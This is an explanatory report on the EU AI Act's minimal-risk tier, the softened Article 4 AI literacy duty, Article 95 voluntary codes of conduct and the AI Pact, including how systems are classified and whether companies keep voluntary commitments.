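# The EU AI Act's minimal-risk tier and voluntary codes of conduct

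## Which AI systems count as minimal risk

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties grow with the harm a use of AI could do to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act bans a short list of practices outright, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and imposes transparency duties on some others, chiefly chatbots and generators of synthetic content. Everything else is usually called "minimal risk". For these systems, the Act contains little beyond a duty to support AI literacy among staff, which lawmakers softened in July 2026, and an invitation to join voluntary codes of conduct.

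Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or person that uses the system under its own authority for non-private purposes. The firm that sells a CV-screening tool is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer. In each member state, a market surveillance authority checks systems and enforces the rules. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also gives the office sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer.

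### A tier made of leftovers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page, its public overview of the law, shows a pyramid of four risk levels with "minimal or no risk" at the base, but the enacted text has no such level. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, charts the law's thirteen chapters, which include chapters for prohibited practices, high-risk systems and transparency but none for the remaining systems. Article 3 does not define "minimal risk", and Article 95, on codes of conduct, refers only to AI systems "other than high-risk AI systems".

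*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) describes minimal risk as a residual category. A system belongs to it if it is on none of the Act's lists, and nobody has to measure its risk first. Lawmakers weighed risks in the abstract when they drew up the lists, and they deemed whatever remained acceptable. Article 3 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating it in either the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines.

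The case for treating the pyramid's "limited risk" level as a separate level is even weaker. Gasiola and colleagues leave it out, citing legal scholars who deny that it is a distinct level of risk. The law's structure supports this view, because transparency duties depend on what a system does, such as conversing with people or generating images, and can apply on top of the high-risk requirements. For example, a chatbot that interviews and scores job applicants is subject to both.

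### The questions that sort a system

The first step in classifying software is to check whether it is an AI system. To qualify, it must be a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. A program that only executes rules a person wrote by hand falls outside the Act. The Act also excludes AI systems that are solely for military, defence, national-security or scientific research purposes.

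Article 5 comes next. It now bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of facial images. The ninth ban, added by the Omnibus and in application since 2 December 2026, covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It applies to purpose-built "nudification" apps, and also to systems where such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. An ordinary image editor that would otherwise be lightly regulated can therefore be prohibited if its safeguards are poor.

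Article 6 then sets out two ways a system can be high-risk. The first covers AI that is itself a product under the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. In the Omnibus, lawmakers narrowed what counts as a safety function, so the provider must intend the AI to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Components that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation do not qualify, even inside a regulated machine.

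The second way in is Annex III, which names eight sensitive areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services
- law enforcement
- migration
- justice and democratic processes

The annex covers only specific uses within each of these areas, and its list is exhaustive until the Commission amends it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May, give many examples of how small differences can decide whether a system is high-risk. A tool that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, while one that scores only companies is not. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering is complying with its own legal obligations, so the Commission does not count the system as law enforcement.

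Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This gives providers a good deal of control over how their systems are classified, which the European Commission tries to limit. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding those uses in the terms of service does not help if the marketing promotes them. A deployer that turns an unlisted system to a high-risk purpose also changes its classification and takes on the provider's duties.

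### Self-exemption

A system that matches an Annex III use can still escape. Under Article 6(3) its provider may find that it poses no significant risk, provided it meets at least one of four conditions. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as polishing a finished text
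- detect patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing documents

Annex I systems have no equivalent exit.

Interpretations differ on how much judgement Article 6(3) requires. Gasiola and colleagues read it as calling for a concrete risk assessment, with the four conditions as indications that risk is low. The European Commission requires no separate assessment of how dangerous a system is. It considers meeting one condition enough, even if some risk remains, but wants the conditions interpreted narrowly. For example, sorting school applications by the grade applied for is procedural, but labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" is a value judgement and fails the test. Adding a human reviewer is not enough by itself to meet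 the conditions. A provider also cannot meet them by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses the combined configuration.

An AI system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, even if it meets one of the four conditions. Profiling is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or likely behaviour. The four conditions cover work that leaves the substance of a decision to someone else, but a profile is already a judgement about the person and is likely to shape the decision that follows. The rule also protects people other than the obvious subjects. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks hiring decisions for inconsistencies loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* (2026), a law-firm briefing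 for employers, concludes that the profiling rule removes a substantial share of human-resources tools from the exemption.

Unlike providers of other minimal-risk systems, the provider of a self-exempted system must document its assessment before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The Omnibus shortened the registration entry but kept the requirement to register, which the European Parliament and Council called crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

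The last question is whether Article 50's transparency duties apply. If they don't, and the earlier questions haven't ruled it out, the system is minimal risk. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reported the Commission's guidance on these duties shortly before they took effect on 2 August 2026. Certain providers of content generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply.

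### Three systems put to the test

A spam filter that learns from examples is a minimal-risk AI system. It counts as AI because it infers from past messages which new ones are unwanted. The Act does not ban it. It is not a safety component, and sorting email is not an Annex III use, so its provider does not need to exempt it from the high-risk tier or register it. Article 50 does not apply because the filter neither converses with anyone nor generates content. If an employer adapted the same classifier to discard weak job applications, which is an Annex III use, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system.

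A shop's customer chatbot is neither prohibited nor high-risk as long as it sticks to deliveries and refunds. However, it falls outside the minimal-risk group because it is subject to a transparency duty under Article 50, which requires that people be able to tell they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The Act imposes few other duties on it. A bank's chatbot that assesses whether a customer can repay a loan would have the same transparency duty and would also be high-risk.

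The CV tool, which converts applications from many file formats into one, is the hardest of the three to classify. Analysing and filtering job applications is an Annex III use, and the European Commission interprets those words broadly, so the tool is on the high-risk list unless it qualifies for an exemption. But the Commission gives file format conversion as an example of a preparatory task, and the tool does no profiling because it evaluates nobody. Its provider can therefore exempt it, document why and register it. The duty to mark generated content does not apply either, because the tool does not substantially alter what applicants wrote. The exemption is lost if the provider adds a suitability score, or if the converter becomes part of a larger system whose joint output influences who gets an interview. McCann FitzGerald lists a similar tool as exempt, a searchable CV database that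 does not score candidates.

### How large the group is

Nobody has counted the AI systems in the EU by tier. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk and most of the others to be low-risk. In March 2023, the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems used in companies and found 18% to be high-risk, 42% low-risk and 40% unclear. Both estimates are outdated because they were based on drafts of the law whose classification criteria differed significantly from the final ones.

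The best current evidence is the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, a 2026 study of 628 German AI startups. The researchers used a web-search model to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the firms' public materials. Five large language models then classified each use by vote, and two human reviewers checked the results. The researchers excluded 69 firms they could not classify. Of the remaining 559, they put 48.3% in the low-risk class, 26.3% under transparency duties and 25.4% in the high-risk class. They found no banned systems.

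The institute is too quick to conclude that the Commission's forecast does not hold for German AI startups, because the two figures measure different things. The Commission forecast a share of applications, while the institute classified each firm by its riskiest use, and the firms average about four uses each. If every firm had exactly four uses, each with the same independent chance *p* of being high-risk, the share of firms with at least one high-risk use would be 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. Setting that to the institute's 25.4% gives a *p* of about 7%, comfortably inside the Commission's range. Uses within one firm surely resemble each other, which pushes the true share of high-risk uses above 7%. In this simple model it could be anywhere up to 25%, so the study does not refute the forecast.

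The study may also overstate the share of high-risk firms because the reviewers did not consider self-exemption, which may let some firms leave that class. The models tended to over-classify, and had marked 49 of the 270 low-risk firms as high-risk before the reviewers corrected them. The reviewers never moved a firm up into the high-risk class, either because the models missed none or because reviewers who had already seen the models' labels were slow to look for misses. Startups also poorly represent all AI in use, much of which is in large companies and public bodies.

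Among the 111 startups building generative AI, only 27.9% were low-risk, while 59.5% had transparency duties. As more products include a language model, systems will move out of the minimal-risk group and fall under Article 50.

The only count for the public sector is partial. In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions, asked them to report their AI systems voluntarily. The EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) counts more than one hundred systems in use or under development, with high-risk uses concentrated in security and justice and in recruitment. It does not give each tier's share. The exercise was meant to find potential high-risk systems, so it would be a weak basis for estimating how many systems are not high-risk.

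### Hard cases and risk hacking

The institute could not classify 69 firms. One sells software that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries, and whether the software performs a safety function depends on where the customer installs it. Another tracks human movement from video for sports clubs and medical clinics, and its public materials do not show whether it can also identify people. Even with full information, a small detail can change the classification. In the appliedAI Institute for Europe's example, shift-planning software might be low-risk if it uses predicted customer numbers, but might easily become high-risk if it uses employees' characteristics.

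Well-staffed public bodies have the same trouble. Velatir's *The EDPS Report Reveals What Most Organizations Already Suspect* quotes the European Data Protection Supervisor's finding that EU institutions "often face difficulties when defining an AI system as high-risk". Velatir adds that many organisations do not know which AI tools their staff use. The company sells software for discovering such tools, so it may overstate the scale of the problem, but a voluntary survey can miss tools that nobody reports.

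Providers can misclassify a system through honest confusion, but they also have an incentive to classify it too low, because obligations rise with the tier and the provider makes the first call. Gasiola and colleagues call this danger "risk hacking". If providers and deployers choose how to quantify risk, they can adjust the method or the system's measurable features until the result falls below the threshold. Gasiola and colleagues argue this from incentives and do not document any cases. The Commission's checklist reading of Article 6(3) would remove much of the room for manipulating the numbers, but a provider could still argue that its tool is merely "preparatory". The registration duty gives authorities a place to look for such claims, but it does not help them find a system whose provider decides that it never matched Annex III at all, because that provider registers nothing.

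The guidelines meant to settle these questions are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

Wrongly classifying a high-risk system as minimal risk has little effect under the Act for now, because the Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for Annex III systems, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for those under Annex I. Until then, a provider of CV-ranking software has barely more to do under the Act than the maker of a spam filter, although other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, still apply to both. According to McCann FitzGerald, Annex III systems already in use before 2 December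 2027 stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, and those used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

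## The AI literacy duty in Article 4

Article 4 requires providers and deployers of AI systems to take measures on the AI literacy of the people who work with those systems, whatever their risk tier. This duty already binds the makers of both the CV-ranking software and the spam filter. A shop that only uses a spam filter is a deployer, so it has the duty too. Minimal-risk AI is therefore subject to a binding duty, though people often describe it as having none.

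Oddly, the exception to the literacy duty covers some high-risk AI. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products on one part of the Annex I list from nearly all of the Act, including Article 4. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to that part of the list. The literacy duty therefore now applies to a spam filter but not to the high-risk safety component of an industrial machine. The AI requirements for that component will come through machinery law.

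### Two versions of the duty

Article 3 defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow providers, deployers and affected persons to deploy AI in an informed way and to become aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The definition includes affected persons, such as loan applicants whom an AI system scores, but the training duty in Article 4 covers only staff and "other persons" who operate or use AI on a provider's or deployer's behalf. According to the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, these other persons can be contractors, service providers or clients.

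Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* reproduces the original wording, which lawmakers replaced in July 2026. Half of the article survived.

| | From 2 February 2025 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Providers and deployers | Unchanged |
| What they must do | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | Take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" |
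| Whose literacy counts | Staff and others who operate or use AI on their behalf | Unchanged |
| What they must consider | People's technical knowledge, experience, education and training; the context of use; the people on whom they will use the AI | Unchanged |
| Result required | A "sufficient" level, which the Act does not define | No specific level for any individual |
| Duties of public bodies | None in this article | Tasks for the Commission, the member states and the AI Board |

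Under the old version, an authority could in principle have asked whether a firm's staff knew enough, but now it can ask only whether the firm took suitable steps to help them learn. A firm that does nothing breaches both versions. It is harder to judge a firm that shows everyone the same generic video, because it has taken a measure but may not have considered its employees' experience and the context of use, as it still must.

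The two versions differ less in practice than in wording. The words "to their best extent" already limited the old duty to making an effort, and the European Commission told firms that they did not have to measure their employees' knowledge. The new sentence about individuals mostly confirms that reading.

The tasks for public bodies are new. The Commission and the member states must support firms' efforts, especially those of small and medium-sized enterprises. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply. The AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives. Article 4 sets no deadline for these tasks.

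### From duty to encouragement and halfway back

In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission criticised the "unspecified obligation" on providers and deployers and proposed that the Commission and member states foster AI literacy instead. The law firm William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) compares the two texts. The original says firms "shall take measures", while the proposal says public bodies "shall encourage" them to do so, which means a firm that ignored the encouragement would not have broken any rule.

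The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council, started from the same voluntary model. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects 21 governments' reactions to a February draft. Under that draft, public bodies would have encouraged firms through training opportunities, information and other "non-legally binding initiatives". Estonia objected, suggesting that public bodies help firms develop literacy instead of taking over the obligation, and that this support could vary with a firm's size. Ireland asked for guidance on what the change would mean for member states and their authorities.

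In March 2026 the Parliament defended a binding duty on firms. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, and the final text combines the two positions. Firms keep a weaker obligation, and public bodies must help them meet it. This is close to what Estonia had proposed.

### The burden argument

In recital 8 of the Omnibus, lawmakers justify softening the duty by arguing that a stringent obligation does not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that it adds a compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. They also call AI literacy a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The Council's February draft had made the stronger claim that a uniform obligation was "ineffective" in achieving its purpose, but lawmakers dropped that claim.

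The evidence on the cost of the literacy duty is weak. The European Parliament and Council refer to data on the burden but give no figure. The Commission carried out no impact assessment because it considered its amendments technical. Its estimated savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million cover the whole AI proposal. The 106 small firms that answered its online consultation were commenting on a wider package of digital laws.

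Another problem is that firms were reporting the burden of a duty that no authority could yet enforce. The strict version applied for almost 18 months, but national authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, six days after the softer version replaced it. The burden may still have been real, because a small firm without a lawyer cannot tell what "sufficient" means and may buy more training than it needs. But the softer wording, "measures to support the development" of literacy, is hardly more precise. Velasco, Pal and Schneider argue in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief for the think tank interface, that the change reduces legal exposure but leaves firms no clearer about what to do.

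The data protection authorities made the most prominent case for a duty on firms. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the EDPS responded to the Commission's proposal in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They argued that providers and deployers should keep their duty to ensure sufficient literacy, because it raises ethical and social awareness of AI's benefits and risks. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) added that any public duty should "complement, not replace" the responsibilities of the organisations that develop and use AI. The final text keeps a duty on firms alongside the public one, but lowers the standard that the EDPB and EDPS wanted to preserve.

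A practical reason to keep some duty on the firm is that a ministry can offer a good general course but does not know which tools a company's sales team uses or what happens when those tools fail. Firms have some incentive to train their employees, since they bear part of the cost of their mistakes, but this only partly makes up for what a general course lacks. Velasco and colleagues observe that corporate training mostly aims at productivity, and that someone good at prompting may still not recognise when a model's output is misleading.

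The Commission's reassurance that training obligations for deployers of high-risk systems would remain is also weaker than it sounds. Article 26 requires those deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and training. Velasco and colleagues describe it as still in force, but lawmakers postponed it along with other high-risk duties. Until it applies, the softened Article 4 is the Act's only general training duty, even for staff who operate CV-ranking or credit-scoring software.

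### Who can punish a breach

National market surveillance authorities supervise most providers and deployers. Their power to impose fines is less clear for breaches of Article 4 than for other breaches. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for breaches of the obligations it lists, which do not include Article 4. Lawmakers added an item to that list in July 2026 but did not add Article 4.

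A breach can nevertheless have consequences, because Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down rules on penalties and other enforcement measures for any infringement of the Act. MuchSkills' *The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4*, a vendor's blog post, understates this requirement by describing member states as "free" to attach their own penalties. Member states have a wide choice of measures, including fines, warnings and other non-monetary measures, but they must consider the economic viability of smaller firms. The same breach could therefore lead to a fine in one country and a warning in another.

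The European Commission expects penalties to be more likely when an incident results from a lack of training or guidance. It also points out that the Act creates no right to compensation. Someone harmed by a badly trained employee would have to sue under national law.

The Commission's 2025 guidance left Article 4 entirely to national authorities, but the Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive authority over "the obligations under this Regulation" for the companies it supervises, with no exception for literacy. This authority covers AI systems built on a model from the same corporate group and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. It applies to the providers of these systems, and to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the same group.

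For these companies, new Article 75c allows fines at the Article 99(4) level for "infringement of any applicable provision of this Regulation, including those not listed" there. The clause does not name Article 4, but its ordinary meaning covers it. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model could face a fine of up to 3% of its turnover for neglecting the AI literacy of the staff who work on it, while a business customer that did the same would face only national penalties. A fine for poor literacy alone still seems unlikely. The AI Office must first send the company its preliminary findings, it can accept binding commitments instead, and the Court of Justice can cancel or reduce any fine.

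### A 20-person firm with a chatbot

A firm of 20 people that uses a commercial chatbot to write marketing texts is a deployer, while the chatbot's provider has the transparency duties. The European Commission has said that a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements must comply with Article 4 and should tell those employees about specific risks such as hallucination (false output that reads like fact).

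The Commission's minimum programme has four parts. The firm should make sure people have a general understanding of AI and the tools in use, consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, consider the risks of its particular system, and then fit its measures to what its people already know and what they use the system for. For this firm, a short session with worked examples would probably be enough. Staff would learn to check every price, product claim and quotation before publication, and to recognise which customer data to keep out of the chatbot. A freelance copywriter who uses the tool for the firm should attend as well. An employee with a degree in AI may need little or no training. Only telling people to read the instructions would be risky, since the Commission warns that this may often be insufficient. The Commission wrote this guidance for the earlier, stricter duty, so a firm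 that follows it should also meet the new one.

The firm does not need to buy a course, test anyone, obtain certificates, appoint an AI officer or set up a governance board. It also does not have to bring its least confident employee up to a set standard. An internal record of the session is optional under the Commission's guidance, but it is the easiest way to show that the firm took some action. MuchSkills advises keeping records of how the firm assessed people's understanding, which goes beyond what the Commission asks.

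Velasco and colleagues would also ask for more, proposing three levels of training based on how people work with AI: a baseline for everyone, an operational level for people whose role requires an AI system, and an oversight level for those who run high-risk systems. Copywriters who must use the chatbot would need the operational level, and the firm would keep training records specific to the tool and a written explanation of why the training fits the role. A colleague who tries the chatbot now and then would need only the baseline. The scheme gives firms the clarity that the law lacks, but a firm of 20 may reasonably resent the paperwork.

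A firm looking for AI literacy practices to follow can consult the Commission's repository. *AI talent skills and literacy* describes more than 40 initiatives, which the Commission gathered through a survey of AI Pact participants between December 2024 and February 2025 and an open survey that spring. The Commission checks entries for transparency and reliability but does not evaluate them, and copying one does not create a presumption of compliance. The new Article 4 calls for examples of how to comply, which would be more useful.

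### Whether training changes anything

Velasco and colleagues cite Eurostat figures showing that 20% of EU enterprises with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share was 55% among large enterprises, and it ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. They also cite a Commission survey which found that nearly a quarter of European workers use AI for work tasks. These figures give a rough idea of how many organisations Article 4 covers, although a survey of firms can miss tools that employees use without telling anyone.

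The brief contains no comparable figure for how many EU firms train their staff. The closest is from the World Economic Forum's 2025 employer survey, in which 77% of firms planned to retrain or upskill staff to work alongside AI. That survey is global and covers plans rather than completed training, and the skills needed to work alongside AI may not include any knowledge of how AI fails. The Commission's repository can't provide the figure either, because the organisations in it volunteered and may not be typical.

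There is even less evidence on effects. Velasco and colleagues conclude that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme, corporate or public, doing what Article 4 calls for. They judged programmes mainly against the old standard, and they may have missed studies because a policy brief is not a systematic search. But they give a good reason to expect few such studies. A 2024 review they cite found that researchers had designed the validated literacy tests for students and the general population, and had tested few of them beyond basic validity. Without a sound test for employees, a firm that records course attendance still can't measure whether attendees learned skills such as spotting a fabricated figure.

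Public programmes have the same weakness. More than a million people worldwide have completed Finland's free Elements of AI course, and the British government aims to train 10 million workers by 2030, with digital badges for those who finish its short courses. These figures measure only how many people the programmes reach. To learn whether training changes how people use AI, researchers would have to compare trained and untrained employees on realistic tasks, for instance by planting errors in a chatbot's drafts and counting how many each group misses. Velasco and colleagues want governments to commission a validated measure before anyone introduces certificates, which could otherwise reward courses that teach nothing.

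## Voluntary codes of conduct and the AI Pact

Apart from the literacy duty, the Act's requirements are voluntary for providers and deployers of minimal-risk AI, who can adopt them through codes of conduct under Article 95. The better-known AI Pact, a Commission scheme of company pledges, is separate and has a different purpose.

### What Article 95 provides for

Article 95(1) requires the AI Office and the member states to "encourage and facilitate" codes that apply some or all of the high-risk requirements, such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, to systems that are not high-risk. A provider could therefore commit to accuracy testing without taking on the full technical documentation. The codes are well suited to systems that providers have themselves exempted from the high-risk tier, such as the CV format converter, because these systems work in sensitive areas. CV-ranking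 software does not qualify, because it counts as high-risk even before the high-risk duties apply.

The second paragraph covers all AI systems, including high-risk ones, and deployers as well as providers. These codes need clear objectives and key performance indicators to measure progress. The paragraph suggests five subjects but allows others:

- the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, where they apply
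- environmental impact, including energy-efficient programming, training and use
- AI literacy
- inclusive design, for example through diverse development teams
- harm to vulnerable people, including poor accessibility for people with disabilities, and to gender equality

The third paragraph of Article 95 lets a provider or deployer write a code alone, or a trade association write one for its members. Either can involve civil society groups and academics. One code can cover several systems if their intended purposes are similar. A company's internal AI policy for one product could probably count as a code.

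Article 95(4) requires the AI Office and the member states to consider the needs of small and medium-sized firms when they encourage codes. In the Omnibus of July 2026, the European Parliament and Council added small mid-caps (companies too large to count as small or medium-sized) because these companies face similar administrative burdens. This was the only change the Omnibus made to Article 95.

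### What joining a code brings

Article 95 contains no approval procedure, no register and no penalty for breaking a code. It also grants no presumption of conformity. When providers of high-risk systems follow an official technical standard, this presumption means that authorities treat them as meeting the corresponding legal requirement. Minimal-risk systems have no such requirement to meet, so the benefits of joining a code are mostly commercial, such as reassuring customers, although a literacy commitment might also help a firm show that it complies with Article 4.

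The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits a business from falsely telling consumers that it has signed a code of conduct or that a public body has endorsed the code. Breaking a code can also be a misleading practice if the business advertised that it was bound by the code, the commitment was firm and verifiable, and the breach is likely to affect consumers' decisions. Member states set the penalties. The directive protects only consumers, so a business customer would have to rely on its contract or on other rules.

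A firm risks little under the directive by promising to "strive for fairness", but a promise of a measurable error rate can be shown to be broken. Firms that want to limit their legal exposure will therefore prefer vague codes, even though Article 95(2) calls for measurable ones.

### A code for a spam filter

Suppose a trade association of email providers wrote a code for spam filters. Even a minimal-risk filter can hide a job offer or a message from a court, and it may make more mistakes in less common languages. The code could contain commitments like these, with purely illustrative thresholds:

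| Basis in Article 95 | Commitment | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirement on accuracy | Test the filter on legitimate mail before each major update | At most 1 legitimate message in 1,000 blocked, in every supported language |
| High-risk requirement on human oversight | Let users find and release blocked messages | Messages kept for at least 30 days |
| Environmental impact | Measure the filter's electricity use | Kilowatt-hours per million messages, published yearly |
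| AI literacy | Train support staff to explain and correct wrongly blocked mail | Share of complaints resolved within two working days |
| Vulnerable people | Make the blocked-mail folder work with screen readers | Accessibility test passed at every release |

To be credible, the code would also need rules on who checks the figures and what happens to a member that misses them. Article 95 mentions "governance mechanisms" but leaves their content to the drafters.

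### Codes of conduct and codes of practice

Companies sign a code of practice to show how they meet duties that already bind them. The Act provides for such codes on general-purpose models and on the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a set of questions and answers from April 2026, providers who sign the general-purpose model code can show compliance by following it, while others must find other adequate ways to do so. Signatories of the labelling code get a similar benefit, as the Commission says in *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) that it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the code.

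The Commission assesses whether codes of practice are adequate. The Omnibus removed its power to approve them through an implementing act, a type of binding Commission decision. The Commission can still impose common rules if it finds a code on AI-generated content inadequate. It has no comparable role for codes of conduct.

Codes of conduct and codes of practice are easy to confuse. The Italian legal site Diritto Bancario presented the *First draft of the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content* (2025) as a "Codice di condotta", or code of conduct. In November 2023, the French, German and Italian governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models behind chatbots, but the final Act uses codes of practice for them. The G7 and Canada have also issued codes of conduct for advanced AI, which are unrelated to Article 95.

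Searches as of December 2026 found no Article 95 code, adopted or in preparation. The European Commission describes both codes of practice in its questions and answers but names no code of conduct, even in the passage on minimal-risk systems. One may still exist, because a company can adopt a code without telling any authority. In contrast, the Commission reported that about 190 organisations had signed the code of practice on AI-generated content by the end of July 2026, within two months of its invitation to sign. About half were small and recent companies. These firms were days away from a binding duty and had something to gain by signing.

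Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the impact and effectiveness of voluntary codes of conduct by 2 August 2028 and every three years after that. It does not explicitly require the Commission to report the results to the Parliament and the Council, although it does for most of the other reviews.

### The AI Pact

The Commission launched the AI Pact in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. It has two parts, which the European Commission calls pillars. The first is a network open to any organisation, including universities and public bodies, whose members exchange practices and attend webinars on the Act. The second consists of pledges by companies that provide or deploy AI, with planned or current actions and a timeline. The pledges are not legally binding. Every signatory makes three core pledges:

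- to adopt an AI governance strategy that encourages the use of AI in the organisation and prepares it to comply with the Act
- to identify which of its AI systems are likely to be high-risk
- to promote AI literacy among its staff

Companies can add optional pledges, for example on human oversight, risk mitigation and the labelling of deepfakes. They can sign until the Act fully applies, currently scheduled for August 2028.

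The Commission announced more than 100 first signatories, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, on 25 September 2024 in *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). Morucci (2024), in *More than 100 companies signed EU Pact for AI*, noted that Meta, Apple and Mistral were missing and saw this as a bad sign for the effectiveness of European standards. The Commission replied that participation was voluntary and helped companies plan work they would have to do anyway. By mid-2026 more than 230 companies had signed. Meta, Apple and Mistral were still not on the Commission's list in July 2026, and neither were Anthropic and xAI, although the Commission warns that new signatories may take time to appear.

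In December 2025 the Commission held an event in Brussels to review the Pact's first year. According to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025), the wider network had 3,265 members, and 63% of the signatories were based in the EU and 23% in the United States. The AI Office had received 105 progress reports. Signatories described awareness campaigns, tailored training and guidelines for everyday AI use. Many had adapted their existing data protection procedures, and larger organisations had shared tools and expertise with smaller ones. Signatories also complained about late standards and guidance, and about the difficulty of working out how the Act interacts with other laws.

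The Commission's summary says that "all signatories" had started internal processes to meet the core pledges, which is only a first step. The 105 reports alone cannot support that statement because they came from fewer than half of the signatories. Later joiners had not yet reached their 12-month deadline.

The Commission gives two different accounts of the optional measures that more than half of the signatories took beyond the core pledges. Its news article lists stronger human oversight, better risk mitigation and more transparency about AI-generated content. *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, a Commission fact page, lists contributions to the literacy repository, support for smaller firms and the reuse of data protection tools. It is therefore unclear how many companies strengthened human oversight.

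The Pact mostly prepares companies for binding duties, so it is not an Article 95 code, which is mainly a way to go beyond them. The AI Office drafted the Pact's pledges and then asked its members for feedback, whereas companies or their associations write Article 95 codes. If the maker of a spam filter signed the Pact, it would write a governance strategy, check for high-risk systems and find none, and promote the AI literacy that Article 4 already requires it to support. It would promise nothing about wrongly blocked mail unless it added an optional pledge. The Pact is more useful to a provider of CV-ranking software, which can use it to prepare for duties that do not yet apply.

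### Whether voluntary commitments work

The closest European precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also provides for codes of conduct. By mid-2024, six years after the GDPR took effect, data protection authorities had approved only two EU-wide codes, both for cloud services, and six national ones. Businesses blamed the slow approval process, a lack of engagement from the authorities and the requirement to set up an accredited monitoring body. The official register, the EDPB's *Codes of conduct*, had 39 entries in mid-2026, but many are requirements for accrediting monitoring bodies, and only three of the first nine are codes.

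The GDPR precedent applies only partly to the AI Act. Article 95 codes should be easier to set up because they need neither approval nor a monitoring body. But a company that follows an approved GDPR code can use it to help demonstrate compliance with binding law, and an Article 95 code offers no such benefit. If few industries wrote codes when there was a legal benefit, even fewer may do so without one.

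Companies can sign voluntary commitments and not keep them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

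The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its company scores are consistent only with the lower figure.) They did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks automatically.

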